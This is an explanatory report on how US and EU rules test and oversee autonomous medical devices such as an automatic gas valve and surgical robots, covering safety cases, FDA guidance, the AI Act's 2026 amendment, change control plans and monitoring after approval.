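A safety case is a structured argument that a device is acceptably safe for a stated use. The manufacturer breaks the main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. For the automatic gas valve, the argument might look like this:

| Claim | Possible evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The valve closes within five seconds once its conditions hold | Formal verification and timed tests of the hardware | A network delay longer than the proof assumed |
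| The conditions hold in nearly all dangerous embolisms | Recorded cases and animal experiments | Patients whose exhaled carbon dioxide stays steady |
| A needless closure seldom causes injury | Simulated operations with surgeons | A closure while a vessel is only partly clipped |
| In an unlisted event, the anaesthetist can override the valve in time | Timed simulations of events that participants do not expect | An anaesthetist who is busy or trusts the valve too much |

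The last claim is the most useful here because it makes the assumption about unlisted events explicit, so a reviewer can ask for evidence. People outside the design team could choose the simulated events and keep them secret from the engineers and participants. This would test whether the fallback works when the designers have not prepared for the specific problem. It would not produce a failure rate for real surgery, since the events depend on what the outsiders can imagine.

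In a safety case, a manufacturer that starts from the conclusion can easily collect evidence that fits it. Reviewers should therefore spend much of their time on the third column, and a claim with no entry there probably needs more work.

### Standards and guidance in the United States

Several international standards require these methods. ISO 14971 covers risk management, and IEC 60601-1-10 covers closed-loop controllers, including their fallback modes, alarms and the data they record. ISO 13485 covers a manufacturer's quality management, and FDA made it part of its quality rules, effective February 2026.

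Surgical robots have their own standard, IEC 80601-2-77. The *Frontiers in Science* article calls it a promising step but notes that regulators still treat most soft-tissue robots as ordinary electrical medical devices, on the grounds that they are not programmable and cannot act autonomously. That description fits a robot that copies the surgeon's hand movements but would not fit SRT-H.

In its nonbinding closed-loop guidance, FDA asks manufacturers to test whether a device meets its specifications in normal and "foreseeable worst-case conditions", though they may justify another approach. Limiting tests to foreseeable conditions is hard to avoid, because nobody can write a test protocol for an event they can't describe. For unforeseeable events, the guidance relies on three general safeguards: limits on what the device can deliver, fallback modes, and people.

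It also recommends entrance criteria, which are facts the device needs before it may start working automatically. These can keep the device from encountering some unforeseen events. If a monitoring system built for operating rooms required staff to confirm that the patient was having surgery, it would not start in intensive care and could not mistake an apnoea test there for a disconnected tube. The criterion works even if nobody anticipated apnoea tests, although staff might learn to confirm it without reading it.

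The guidance is unusually demanding about human factors, and lists complacency, automation bias, loss of situational awareness and loss of skill as hazards of automation. If the instructions tell users to recognise an unsafe condition and intervene, FDA wants test results showing that this is adequate protection. A manufacturer would have trouble showing this if its users accepted most of the wrong suggestions, as the surgeons in the overlay experiment did.

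FDA adds that simulations cannot always predict errors in the use of automation, so some tests may have to take place in real clinical use. It suggests letting trainees experience automation failures during practice so they learn to question the machine. This advice is sensible given the evidence on rehearsal, but the guidance sets no minimum number of users or failures.

The closed-loop guidance gives only brief advice on machine learning and directs manufacturers to discuss it with FDA. A separate draft guidance from January 2025 covers AI-enabled device software more fully. The 67-page draft follows a device through its whole life, including its data, risks and user interface (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). FDA had not finalised the draft when it compiled its list of planned guidance.

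### European law after the 2026 amendment

In Europe, these machines fall under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which places closed-loop systems in class III, its highest risk class. A notified body, an independent organisation authorised to assess products, therefore has to check closed-loop systems before sale. The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for "high-risk" AI systems. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, most AI-enabled medical devices fall into this category because a notified body has to assess them.

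Two of the AI Act's duties matter most for unexpected events. Article 15 requires a high-risk system to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can detect anomalies and unexpected performance, stay aware of automation bias, override the output, and stop the system safely.

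Neither article sets a failure rate. Article 14 mainly concerns what the design lets a supervisor do, so a manufacturer might cite a stop button and a clear display as evidence of compliance. The FDA is stricter on this point because it asks for evidence that users actually intervene in time, although this is only a recommendation.

These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an amendment adopted in July 2026, postponed them by a year. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* confirms the new date for AI embedded in medical devices.

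| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amendment enters into force |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the European Commission to limit duplicate duties |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin to apply to AI in medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The content of the duties could still change. According to the text in *AI Act Documents* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the Commission may limit the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, including those on robustness and oversight, where device law protects patients at least as well. The Commission also proposed a wider revision of device law in December 2025, according to the UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023*. Taylor Wessing expects the revision to make device law the main framework for medical AI. The European Parliament aims to vote on its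 position in early 2027, according to a progress report by the Council of the EU (2026).

The amendment also narrowed the definition of a safety component. A feature that only assists the user or improves efficiency no longer counts as one, unless its failure would endanger somebody. An automatic gas valve would clearly still count because its purpose is to prevent harm. A feature that a manufacturer presents as a convenience but that surgeons come to rely on for safety will be harder to classify.

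### The burden on written rules and on learned models

Designers of rule-based systems face fewer questions about data, but they also have to justify their rules. FDA asks for the clinical evidence behind each set of rules and for any differences between that evidence and the device. In its example, a study tested hourly adjustments to an infusion using a fixed table, and a controller applies the same table more often. The more frequent updates could affect patients differently, so the study alone would not prove the controller safe.

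For a learned controller, FDA wants a description of the model, the training process and how the manufacturer divided the data between training and testing. The manufacturer also has to describe how the patients in the data represent those who will use the device. This burden is heavier than for a rule-based controller and has no clear end point, because nobody can review a neural network weight by weight the way an engineer can review all 27 rules in the system by Agarwal and colleagues.

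The AI Act may cover systems built on written rules. The European Union's amendment lists the types of AI that notified bodies may apply to assess, including symbolic AI and expert systems, but the Act's preamble excludes systems that only execute rules written entirely by people. The Act therefore probably covers a planner that draws its own conclusions from encoded knowledge, but probably not a threshold alarm. Manufacturers of systems between these two will need legal advice.

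Validating a rule-based system differs most from validating a neural network when the manufacturer changes something. If an engineer adds "not apnoea_test(T)" to the rule for a disconnected tube, a program can list every conclusion that depends on the rule, and the engineer can repeat the relevant proofs and tests. Retraining a neural network can alter its output for any input, including inputs unrelated to the reason for the change, so strictly speaking, 30 faultless responses by the old version do not count towards validating the new one.

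Manufacturers can keep recordings of rare events and test each new version on them, but the results become less reliable when the same recordings are repeatedly used to choose between versions. Suppose a company has recordings of ten embolisms and trains 20 candidate models, each of which misses one embolism in five on average. If the models' errors are independent, there is about a 90% chance that at least one candidate detects all ten. The company could then choose that model for its perfect score, even though it would miss a fifth of embolisms in use. Models trained on the same data usually make overlapping errors, which makes a perfect score by chance less likely, but it would be safer to also test the chosen model on a second set of recordings that the developers never see.

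### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer agree on future updates with FDA before making them. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will make and test them, and their risks. According to RAPS (2024), a society for regulatory professionals, FDA finalised its guidance on such plans in December 2024 and added a section on tracking software versions. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, describe a version from August 2025. Changes covered by the plan need no new application, but others may. Bloomberg Law's *FDA Guidance Eases Burden for AI-Enabled Medical Device Changes* (2025) describes the covered changes as minor and lists surgical robots among the devices that could benefit.

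A plan for an embolism detector might allow retraining twice a year on new recordings, provided that the new version misses no more embolisms and raises no more false alarms than the old one on a hidden test set. The plan would probably not allow a detector that had only displayed warnings to start closing the valve, because that changes what the device does to patients.

The plan lists foreseen changes. When COVID-19 arrived, a sepsis model would have needed an update for a disease its developers could not have named. A well-written plan could cover such an update without naming the disease, by describing the type of change and the tests it must pass. But the tests would need labelled cases, which hospitals did not have in the first weeks, so switching off the alerts would still have been the quickest response.

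European law gives manufacturers an incentive not to update their systems. Under the amended EU text, a high-risk system already on the market before the new duties begin has to meet them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A manufacturer could therefore avoid the duties by leaving an old model unchanged, even when an improved version would be safer. The 2030 deadline for systems intended for public authorities limits this problem, but how much depends partly on which hospitals count as public authorities.

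### Monitoring after approval

Widespread use can supply the cases that testing before approval cannot. If surgeons used the gas valve in a million operations a year, an event that occurs in 1 of 10,000 would happen about 100 times. The manufacturer would have its first 30 cases in less than four months.

These cases are useful only if hospitals record each event and what the machine did. The FDA recommends that closed-loop devices log their settings, every mode change, the number of times clinicians intervened, and anything else needed to find the cause of a failure. With such a log, an investigator could reconstruct an override without relying on a nurse's memory.

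The log omits events that nobody recognises. If staff diagnosed an embolism only when the machine warned of one, the log would contain no missed embolisms, and the detector would appear to have caught every one. Hospitals would need an independent way to find the misses, such as expert review of every operation with a sudden, unexplained fall in blood pressure.

Manufacturers can detect some problems without knowing the right answer in each case. They can check whether the inputs have changed, perhaps because a hospital has bought new monitors, or whether the machine is raising more alerts per patient. Tracking alerts per patient would have detected the increase in sepsis alerts early in the pandemic. It would not have shown whether the alerts were wrong, and it would have missed any change that left the overall number of alerts the same.

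### The *Frontiers in Science* proposals

Regulators normally approve a device in the form the manufacturer submits, according to *AI-embodied surgical robots can revolutionize surgery* (2026), a news item on the *Frontiers in Science* article. An adaptive system keeps adjusting its parameters in use, so after a while it no longer matches that form. The article notes that most AI software approved by the FDA has fixed parameters and needs another review if they change.

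For adaptive devices, *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* proposes standard protocols that specify the updates, the tests and the patients involved. Regulators would make spot checks, and manufacturers would have to keep audit trails and run automatic checks for declining performance. Device incident databases would have separate categories for AI failures, such as drift, unstable algorithms and security weaknesses. These categories would have helped anyone trying to work out whether the reports about TruDi were related to its new software.

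These proposals are reasonable, but a spot check tests only the kinds of cases it includes. A regulator that tested an adaptive embolism detector on 100 ordinary operations would learn whether it raised too many false alarms, but almost nothing about how it responds to an embolism. The regulator would need its own collection of recorded rare events, kept secret from manufacturers, and several countries would probably have to pool their recordings to build one.

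The article also suggests that more autonomous robots may have to move from US class II (moderate risk) to class III. It criticises the common 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows that a device is similar to one already on the market. Over several rounds of this, a product can gain major new features without a thorough review, which is known as "predicate creep". The article cites a study in which recalls of AI devices mostly involved recently approved products with poor clinical validation, often from the 510(k) route. That route may appear often in the recalls only because most AI devices reach the US market that way.

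A move to class III would usually bring more clinical evidence, which would help reveal common failures much more than rare ones.

The article also predicts that retrospective studies, in which AI constructs a virtual comparison group from patient records, will replace some randomised trials. This change could weaken the evidence. Such studies could include far more patients, and therefore more rare events. But the blood pressure index looked much better in selected recordings than in later comparisons, so retrospective studies are better suited to finding problems than to proving a benefit.

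### Whether heavier demands delay useful devices

Manufacturers object that additional requirements can delay a device without making it safer. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* uses the example of software that helps pathologists detect cancer. Device law already requires the developer to show that the software works clinically and to monitor it after sale, and the trade association argues that a separate AI assessment would not add "a single meaningful patient safety check". The European Parliament supported moving the AI requirements into device law, but MedTech Europe reports that the Council's preference for parallel rules prevailed.

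MedTech Europe represents companies that would save money under a single procedure, and notified bodies dispute part of its argument. Their association, Team-NB, replies that a single integrated assessment was always planned and that developers would have to meet the same requirements either way. But it shares the concern about delay, because notified bodies for medical devices may need a new authorisation under the AI Act.

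Delaying a device that works can lead to avoidable deaths. Suppose the gas valve would save one patient in every 100,000 operations and surgeons could use it in a million operations a year. Each year of delay would lead to ten avoidable deaths. But if needless closures led to a fatal injury in 1 of every 50,000 operations, the valve would kill 20 patients a year and save ten. Both effects are so rare that a trial with a few thousand patients could not show whether the valve saves more patients than it kills, so settling the argument about delay requires the evidence that the extra requirements are meant to produce.

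In a commentary published with *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics*, Singh and Kavoussi want safeguards that leave surgeons free to innovate and to develop the judgement they need to oversee autonomous systems. A rule that discouraged every departure from the machine's plan might make operations more uniform but leave surgeons less able to handle an unusual one.

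A manufacturer can reduce the conflict by releasing a device with less power to act. The gas valve's software could first run silently, recording when it would have closed the valve while the anaesthetist works as usual. Experts would compare those moments with what happened to the patient. This would measure detection and false alarm rates over many operations at almost no risk. It would not show whether closing the valve helps, so the next stage would still need a trial in which the software closes the valve and someone stands by to reopen it.
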